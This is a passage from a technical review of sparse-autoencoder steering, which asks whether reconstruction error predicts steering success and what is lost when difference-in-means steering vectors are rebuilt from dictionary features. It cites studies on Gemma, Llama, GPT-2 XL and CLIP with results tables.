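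It is harder to say how much the tuning of strengths contributed. Jørgensen and Hansen write that the benchmark used one strength for all latents, whereas they chose one for each latent. But *AxBench* says that it chose the best factor for each method and each concept. If that is right, the tuning differed only in the range of strengths and the number of instructions.

The comparison with LoRA is probably biased in favor of the SAE. The LoRA score comes from the benchmark's own concepts, while the SAE score comes from forum tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher with the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest this may be because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might have scored higher with the tags as well.

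The selected latents scored almost as well as prompting on including the concept but fell further behind on the other two criteria. With a "China" latent clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave this answer full marks for the concept and zero for following the instruction, so the overall score was zero. With an "alcohol" latent clamped, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added advice to drink responsibly, and scored 1.5.

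The same method didn't steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs, even though it also kept the error in that case. The paper doesn't establish why, but the SAEs, the model and the selected latents are all possible causes.

The choice of latents also affects steering results in CLIP. Chatzoudis and colleagues found similar training images for each test image and split them into two groups based on their true labels. They then steered towards latents that were stronger in the group with the most common label. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy by about 21 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for amplifying every active latent. Both edits kept the reconstruction error.

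The labels accounted for most of the result, though. For ViT-B/32, subtracting the average activations of the two groups without an SAE gave 81.85%, compared with 81.95% for the SAE version. On Tiny ImageNet with the same encoder, the version without an SAE did better, at 80.38% against 73.27%.

### Does better reconstruction predict better interventions?

If keeping the error protects an edit, the size of the error might matter less. Ma and colleagues tested a version of this with six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma 3 1B. They measured whether FVU predicts how closely the effect of removing several latents at once matches the sum of their individual effects.

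As in their experiments described earlier, they removed random subsets of latents and kept the error. They explain that they didn't splice because the run with all latents intact would then measure the SAE's reconstruction. Their method makes that run measure the original model, so different SAEs share the same starting point.

Their additivity measure is the share of variance in the model's behavior that the best sum of individual latent effects does not explain. Suppose there are two latents, each kept independently with probability one half, and the behavior is 1 if both are kept and 0 otherwise. The variance is $\tfrac{1}{4} - \tfrac{1}{16} = \tfrac{3}{16}$. The best additive prediction has a mean squared error of $\tfrac{1}{16}$, so the measure is one third. It would be zero if each latent had the same effect whether or not the other was kept.

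Ma and colleagues compared this measure and FVU with two kinds of mistake the additive model makes. Sign error is how often the model predicts a change in the wrong direction. Selection regret is how much worse the combination of latents it predicts will work best performs than the best one tested, relative to the range of results. The table gives rank correlations across prompts and SAEs, where 0 means no relationship.

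| Behavior | FVU and selection regret | FVU and sign error | Additivity measure and selection regret | Additivity measure and sign error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the correct name | 0.028 | −0.013 | 0.199 | 0.396 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.005 | −0.114 | 0.235 | 0.430 |
| Copying a name | 0.011 | −0.080 | 0.220 | 0.269 |

FVU barely predicted either kind of mistake, and its weak correlations with sign error had the wrong sign. The additivity measure did better, but partly because it and both kinds of mistake all measure how well the same additive model fits, so the FVU result is more informative.

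The result is also narrow, because the experiment tests whether someone can predict the joint effect of removing latents, not whether a steering edit achieves its goal. An SAE could have perfectly additive latents that don't correspond to any concept worth steering.

In a separate experiment, the same team took 16 published steering vectors for Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different layer, and added them in 1,024 combinations. They measured accuracy on 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Predicting accuracy by adding up the vectors' individual effects left about 64% of the variance unexplained. Including effects for pairs of vectors reduced this to 39%, although it made the predictions worse in some subjects. Adding steering vectors keeps the reconstruction error at every layer, so keeping the error doesn't make the combined effect of several edits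 predictable.

Other results suggest that reconstruction is a poor guide to steering when the inputs resemble the SAE's training data. Jørgensen and Hansen found that SAEs with more active latents, which normally reconstruct better, didn't steer much differently from those with about 10. When Chatzoudis and colleagues varied the width of their CIFAR-100 SAEs by a factor of 4 and the number of active latents by a factor of 8, accuracy after steering stayed between 64.10% and 64.61%.

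The steering vectors from those SAEs were often very different. Two SAEs whose accuracies were within 0.01 points of each other produced vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.14.

That is surprising, because each vector is a multiple of $\hat{x} - b$, which should resemble $x - b$ when the reconstruction is good. If two SAEs have the same $b$ and each has an FVU of $F < 1/2$, the cosine between their vectors is at least $1 - 2F$. A cosine of 0.14 therefore means that either at least one SAE had an FVU of about 0.43 or more, or the two had learned different values of $b$. The difference between the vectors hardly affected accuracy.

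In one experiment in the same paper, steering improved as reconstruction got worse. The team added a term to the SAE's training loss that pulls the latents of each image towards the average for its class. As they increased the weight of this term, FVU rose from 0.34 to 0.57, and accuracy on CIFAR-100 after steering rose from 68.80% to 70.76%. This means that latents aligned with the task can help steering more than an accurate reconstruction does. It doesn't mean that error is beneficial, because the extra term gives the SAE information about the classes.

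### Using FVU to decide when to steer

Chatzoudis and colleagues nevertheless recommend FVU as a warning sign. They trained one SAE on images from CIFAR-100, CUB-200 and Tiny ImageNet together and used it for steering on these three datasets and six others. They calculated the FVU of each image and skipped the edit if it was above a threshold. The threshold in the table is the 99th percentile of FVU on training images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

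| Images | Original | Always steered | Steered if FVU is low | Share steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.07 | 64.63 | 64.63 | 100% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 56.64 | 59.73 | 58.65 | 98.63% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 31.61 | 30.76 | 31.57 | 85.52% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 78.53 | 79.72 | 78.76 | 23.82% |
| Flower102 | 63.70 | 64.11 | 64.34 | 22.72% |
| SUN (scenes) | 51.79 | 45.78 | 51.92 | 6.97% |
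| Food101 | 80.72 | 81.06 | 80.70 | 0.89% |
| CUB-200 | 51.76 | 48.81 | 51.79 | 0.62% |
| Aircraft | 24.87 | 18.57 | 24.87 | 0.09% |

The rule prevented the serious losses. Without it, steering lowered scores by about 3 points on CUB-200 and 6 on both SUN and Aircraft. The average FVU on CUB-200 was about 1.93, so the error was about 1.4 times as long as the activation's distance from the mean, and always returning the mean would have given a smaller error.

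But steering didn't always reduce accuracy when FVU was high. The rule rejected most images in six datasets. Steering every image reduced accuracy in three of them and slightly improved it in the other three. Skipping is still sensible because the losses were much larger than the gains, although skipping lost most of the improvement on Caltech101.

The EuroSAT results are a stronger reason for doubt. With a stricter threshold, the rule steered only the 54% of images with the lowest FVU, and accuracy fell to 30.39%, lower than with steering every image or steering none. If FVU could identify the individual images that steering helps, these images should have been the safest to steer.

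The rule's reported accuracy on Tiny ImageNet with the loosest threshold also looks inconsistent. It differs by 1.09 points from the accuracy of steering every image, but the rule steered 99.34% of the images, so the difference could be at most 0.66 points. The two results probably come from slightly different setups.

### Why FVU can matter in one study and not the other

The studies by Ma and colleagues and Chatzoudis and colleagues both keep the error, so a difference in error handling can't explain why FVU looks useful in one and useless in the other. The edits use the reconstruction differently. The CLIP method amplifies every active latent, which means that the reconstruction itself supplies the steering direction. Since $Wf = x - b - e$, its edit is

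$$x + \alpha Wf = x + \alpha(x - b) - \alpha e .$$

The method keeps $e$ in the activation, but its edit equals an ideal amplification of $x - b$ minus $\alpha e$, so a large error changes the direction of the edit. Adding a multiple of one decoder vector instead gives $x + s\,d_i$, where the size of the error has no direct effect. Removing a few latents also leaves most of the reconstruction out of the edit.

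The range of inputs also matters. Chatzoudis and colleagues applied one SAE to kinds of images it was not trained on, where reconstruction could fail completely. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one site in a language model on three simple tasks. FVU may detect complete failures well but still rank SAEs poorly when they all work reasonably well.

Even on unfamiliar images, the error may not be what causes the harm. Let $m$ be the average activation for a new dataset, such as the aircraft photos. The deviation that the CLIP method amplifies then splits into two parts:

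$$x - b = (x - m) + (m - b).$$

The second part is the same for every aircraft photo, so it can't help distinguish one aircraft from another. Amplifying it could bias the model towards particular classes even if the SAE reconstructed every image perfectly. Training a new SAE on aircraft photos raised accuracy after steering to 27.69%, almost 3 points above the original model, but this changed both the error and the center $b$.

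Two further runs could separate these causes. The first would keep the shared SAE's dictionary and encoder but measure deviations from $m$ instead of $b$ when steering. The second would amplify $x - b$ directly, without an SAE. If it did as much damage on aircraft photos as steering with the SAE did, the high FVU would be a sign of unfamiliar images and not the cause of the damage.

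## What is lost when a steering vector is rebuilt from dictionary features?

Researchers compute difference-in-means vectors, like those in *AxBench*, directly from activations, without an SAE. They rebuild these vectors from an SAE's decoder vectors to find out which concepts they contain, or to remove the parts that don't help. The rebuilt vector usually omits part of the original, and this missing part differs from the reconstruction error on a single activation.

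### From contrasting prompts to a sum of decoder vectors

A common recipe starts from multiple-choice questions. As Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, describe it, one makes two copies of each question, appends the answer that shows a behavior to the first copy and the opposite answer to the second, and records the activation at the answer letter. The steering vector is the average difference over all $N$ questions:

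$$v = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{q} \left(x_q^{+} - x_q^{-}\right).$$

The vector splits into latents and errors just as the activations do:

$$v = \sum_i \delta f_i\, d_i + \delta e .$$

As before, $\delta$ marks a difference between two averages, here the positive prompts minus the negative ones. The SAE's bias cancels.

Any part of the error shared by the two kinds of prompt also cancels, and random variation averages out. Suppose each error has length 40 and varies independently from prompt to prompt, while $v$ has length 10. With 300 pairs, the random part of $\delta e$ has length about $40\sqrt{2/300} \approx 3.3$, so its squared length is about 11% of that of $v$. With one pair, its length would be about 57, though it would probably be smaller if the two prompts shared most of their words, because their errors would be similar.

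A systematic difference doesn't average out. If the SAE misses the concept itself, $\delta e$ can make up most of $v$ even when the FVU is low, because $v$ is short compared with an activation. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report from 2024, gives an example. It compares two SAEs of the same size for the small chat model Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and one on chatbot conversations. On conversations, they explained 75% and 81% of the variance, which is a modest gap. The report then rebuilt a "refusal direction", the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones, and measured the remainder as

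$$\frac{\lVert v - \hat{v} \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

The SAE trained on conversations had a much smaller reconstruction error than the one trained on web text. The report found that, with refitted coefficients, it took more than 32 latents from the web-text SAE to beat a single latent from the conversation SAE.

### Anger and weddings in GPT-2 XL

In *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, Conmy and Nanda (2024) ran one of the first tests of this kind, using two existing steering vectors for GPT-2 XL. Their SAEs had 131,072 latents, most of which never activated, and an L0 of about 60. Splicing one of these SAEs into the model raised the loss from 2.88 to 3.06. Conmy and Nanda judged each steering vector by how often the model's continuations contained words from a target list and by how much the vector raised the loss on ordinary text. One vector was better than another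 if it produced more target words at the same loss.

The anger vector was the difference between the activations on "Anger" and "Calm", and it was added to the activations on the prompt "I think you're". Conmy and Nanda ran the "Anger" activation through the SAE and took the strongest latent, which accounted for 16% of the summed activation strengths. Its decoder vector alone worked better than the original vector at every trade-off between the two measures, so the rest of the vector, including its remainder, wasn't needed for this effect. The word-list measure was crude, though, and counted "I think you're a fool" as a failure because no word in the continuation was on the list.

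Rebuilding the wedding vector from dictionary features gave mixed results. The original vector was the difference between the model's activations on "I talk about weddings constantly" and "I do not talk about weddings constantly".

| Vector | Compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Difference between the SAE reconstructions of the two prompts | slightly worse overall: notably worse at medium lengths, slightly better at small and large ones |
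| Hand-picked interpretable latents from the positive prompt | much worse |
| Original vector with two latents for spaces projected out | better |

The first row tells us the most about the remainder, because its vector lacks only $\delta e$. Dropping $\delta e$ made the vector worse, but much less so than dropping the latents that the two researchers hadn't picked. Some of the important ones were active on the negative prompt. When the researchers started from the strongest latents on the positive prompt, adding the top three or five latents that were active only on the negative prompt improved the vector drastically. They couldn't explain why, since the first three of these seemed to concern the word "constantly", which is in both prompts.

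In the third row, the two latents responded to spaces that the method had added to make the prompts equally long. This edit keeps $\delta e$, so it doesn't depend on an accurate reconstruction. It also shows that when a vector is built from only one pair of prompts, accidental differences in wording don't average out.

### Why an encoder misreads a steering vector

One shortcut is to run $v$ through the encoder as if it were an activation. Mayne and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with vectors for seven behaviors, using a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 14 with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 173. Their main case was corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct it.

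The first problem is that a steering vector looks nothing like the encoder's training data. The encoder computes $w_i \cdot v + \beta_i$ for latent $i$, where $\beta_i$ is that latent's entry in the encoder bias. Steering vectors are much shorter than activations, so the bias dominates. To demonstrate this, the team encoded a vector of zeros, which contains no concept at all:

| Latent | Strength on the zero vector | Strength on the corrigibility vector |
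|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 89.06 | 95.04 |
| 15603 | 35.94 | 36.34 |
| 7589 | 19.80 | 18.89 |
| 2350 | 10.74 | 11.35 |

Latents 4888 and 15603 also ranked first and second for the other six behaviors. Someone who read these lists as explanations would conclude that sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility are nearly the same thing.

Making the steering vector $v$ longer doesn't help. Activations have a large component that is present whatever the prompt, and the encoder bias offsets it, so $w_i \cdot \bar{x} + \beta_i$ is close to zero for the average activation $\bar{x}$. The subtraction that produces $v$ removes this component. Multiplying $v$ by a constant $c$ gives $c\,w_i \cdot v + \beta_i$, which still includes the bias but not the component it offsets.

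The second problem is that latents can't take the negative values needed to represent features that are stronger on the negative prompts than on the positive ones. For corrigibility, 51.2% of the latents active on either kind of prompt were stronger on the negative prompts. Among the 100 latents with the largest average difference, 44 to 58 were stronger on the negative prompts, depending on the behavior. The encoder tends to set such latents to zero, so they look irrelevant to the steering vector.

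A negative component can also appear as a positive value on the wrong latent. Latent 14004 was active on negative corrigibility prompts, so the steering vector $v$ points away from its decoder vector. The decoder vectors of latents 14004 and 3517 point in roughly opposite directions (cosine −0.82), so $v$ points towards the decoder vector of latent 3517. The encoder therefore activates latent 3517, even though it was rarely active on prompts of either kind.

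Neither problem accounts for the first row of the wedding table, because Conmy and Nanda encoded the two prompts separately there. They also don't fit the worst failure from that period well. *Extracting SAE task features for ICL* (2024) studied task vectors, which are average activations from prompts that list worked examples of a task. Adding one to a prompt without examples makes the model do the task. In the small model Phi-3 Mini, replacing the vector for English-to-Spanish translation with its SAE reconstruction almost completely destroyed its effect. A task vector is an average rather than a difference, so it keeps the component that all activations share and doesn't particularly require negative latents. The SAE may have failed to capture the parts of the vector that produce its effect.

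### Fitting the decoder vectors directly

Another option is to ignore the encoder and look for a few coefficients $c_i$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert v - \sum_i c_i\, d_i \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Gradient pursuit, the iterative search mentioned earlier, can do this. It doesn't use the encoder bias, which solves the first problem. The second remains unless the coefficients can be negative. Suppose $v = -d_{14004}$, and latent 3517 is the closest match with a positive coefficient. The best fit using only that latent is $0.82\,d_{3517}$, which leaves $1 - 0.82^2 \approx 33\%$ of the squared length in the remainder. A coefficient of $-1$ on latent 14004 leaves no remainder.

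The part of a steering vector left over after fitting it with decoder vectors depends on the rules of the fit as well as on the dictionary. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and 16,384 decoder vectors almost certainly span all of them, so a fit with signed coefficients and no limit on their number would leave no remainder, even for a vector of pure noise. A reported remainder is therefore meaningful only alongside the number of latents allowed and whether their coefficients could be negative.

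Negative coefficients also make the interpretation ambiguous. Mayne and colleagues point out that the same vector might suppress latent 14004 when added to an activation that contains it, and activate latent 3517 when added to one that doesn't, so each description could be right for some prompts.

Steering vectors fitted from dictionary features have had mixed success. *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* (2024) used gradient pursuit to rebuild vectors for Phi-3 Mini from SAE latents. A few latents were enough to rebuild a refusal direction well, but a sycophancy vector rebuilt from three latents was less effective than the original. In Gemma and Gemma 2, no sparse combination of latents reproduced the effect of the sycophancy vector.

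For task vectors, the 2024 post on task features started from the encoder's latents and tuned their coefficients to lower the model's loss on the task. This cut the number of latents from about 100 to between 8 and 15, and the new vectors did as well as the originals or better. However, the tuning optimizes for task performance rather than similarity to the original vector, and the post rates the method's faithfulness to that vector as low, so the improvement doesn't show that the original worked through the same latents. In later work on Gemma 1 2B, *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits for Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a sparse sum of latents approximates task vectors well.

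Mayne and colleagues propose encoding each prompt's activation before subtracting, which gives exactly the coefficients $\delta f_i$. The encoder receives only real activations, and the coefficients can have either sign. For the refusal direction in Phi-3 Mini, this procedure selected the same two latents as gradient pursuit. But it can't recover $\delta e$, and each pair of prompts introduces two encoder errors. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) describes the usual approach in recent SAE steering as encoding before subtracting, then keeping only the most prominent latents. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead trains an SAE on steering vectors. This removes the mismatch with the training data, but the coefficients still can't be negative.

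Keeping very few latents can make steering less effective for some behaviors. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) reports that on Gemma 2 9B, a mean-difference vector produced correctly formatted JSON in 97.56% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the best single latent. Single latents did better on mathematics.

### Amplifying selected latents before taking the difference

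So far, rebuilding a vector has mostly weakened its effect. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, report the opposite. They alter the activations first and compute the concept vector from the altered ones. They score each latent by the absolute difference between its average strengths on positive and negative prompts, divided by a measure of its variance, and select the $k$ highest-scoring latents. In every activation, they multiply the selected latents by a factor $m$ between 10 and 100, leave the other latents unchanged, decode, and add an error term $\epsilon$.

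The term $\epsilon$ is the ordinary reconstruction error $e$, measured with no latents changed. This needs specifying because the paper uses the same symbol for the original and the edited reconstruction. If $\epsilon$ were the difference between the original activation and the edited reconstruction, adding it would restore the original activation and the method would do nothing.

Let $v_S$ be the contribution of the selected latents to $v$ and $v_R$ the contribution of the rest, so that $v = v_S + v_R + \delta e$. For a difference in means, the new vector is

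$$v' = m\,v_S + v_R + \delta e .$$

The paper calls its method noise filtering because its equations reduce the weight of $v_R$ and $\delta e$ relative to $v_S$ to between 1% and 10%, but they remove neither term. A true filter would set the unselected latents to zero. If it added $\epsilon$ back in the same way, it would give $v_S + \delta e$, which drops $v_R$ but keeps $\delta e$ at full weight.

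The test counted how many of 50 answers per concept showed the desired behavior. These are the gains over the unsteered Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points:

| Concept | Difference in means | With selected latents amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 12 | 18 |
| Positive product reviews | 38 | 44 |
| Left-leaning political speech | 20 | 36 |
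| Positive tweets | −2 | 2 |

Amplification helped in every row of the table, and it also helped vectors from linear probes. But with 50 prompts, one answer is worth 2 points, so most of the gains in the table amount to two or three answers. Zhao and colleagues also tried 35 combinations of $k$ and $m$ for Llama, while the plain vectors have neither parameter to tune. If they picked the best combination on the same 50 prompts, part of the gain is luck. On Gemma 2 2B, the change for difference-in-means vectors ranged from −2 to +4 points.

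To support the claim that the unselected latents carry noise, the team amplified those latents instead, for three concepts. Steering success generally fell as the amplification factor rose. Too much of the unselected latents therefore does harm, but they may still be useful, since amplifying them also shrinks the selected latents' share of the vector. In some cases success hardly changed, which the team suggests is because some latents relevant to the concept were not selected.

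A later comparison suggests that a steering vector can work well without the remainder. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds vectors entirely from decoder vectors, with positive or negative coefficients, so they contain no $\delta e$. The task was to make a model write one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as questions about causes or alternatives. These vectors beat a reimplementation of the amplification method for six of the seven kinds on Llama-3.1-8B and for most kinds on Gemma 2 9B. Morise also chose and weighted the latents differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of leaving out $\delta e$.

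### A control for the discarded part

A direct test would steer with $v_S$, $v_R$ and $\delta e$ separately. Adding each part at its natural length would show how much it contributes to the full vector's effect, and rescaling it to the length of $v$ would show whether its direction can steer at all. The baseline would be random vectors of the same length with a realistic covariance, like those of Lee and Heimersheim, compared at an equal rise in loss on ordinary text. If $v_R$ and $\delta e$ steer no better than random vectors, they have no steering effect of their own. They might still matter in combination with $v_S$, so the experimenter would also need to remove each part from $v$ and measure the change.

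Computing $v_R$ and $\delta e$ twice, from two separate halves of the prompts, would also help. If a part is only noise from the particular prompts, the cosine between its two versions should be near zero. A high cosine would mean that the positive and negative prompts differ consistently in that part. Only the steering test can rule out that this difference is irrelevant to the concept, like the padding spaces in the wedding prompts.
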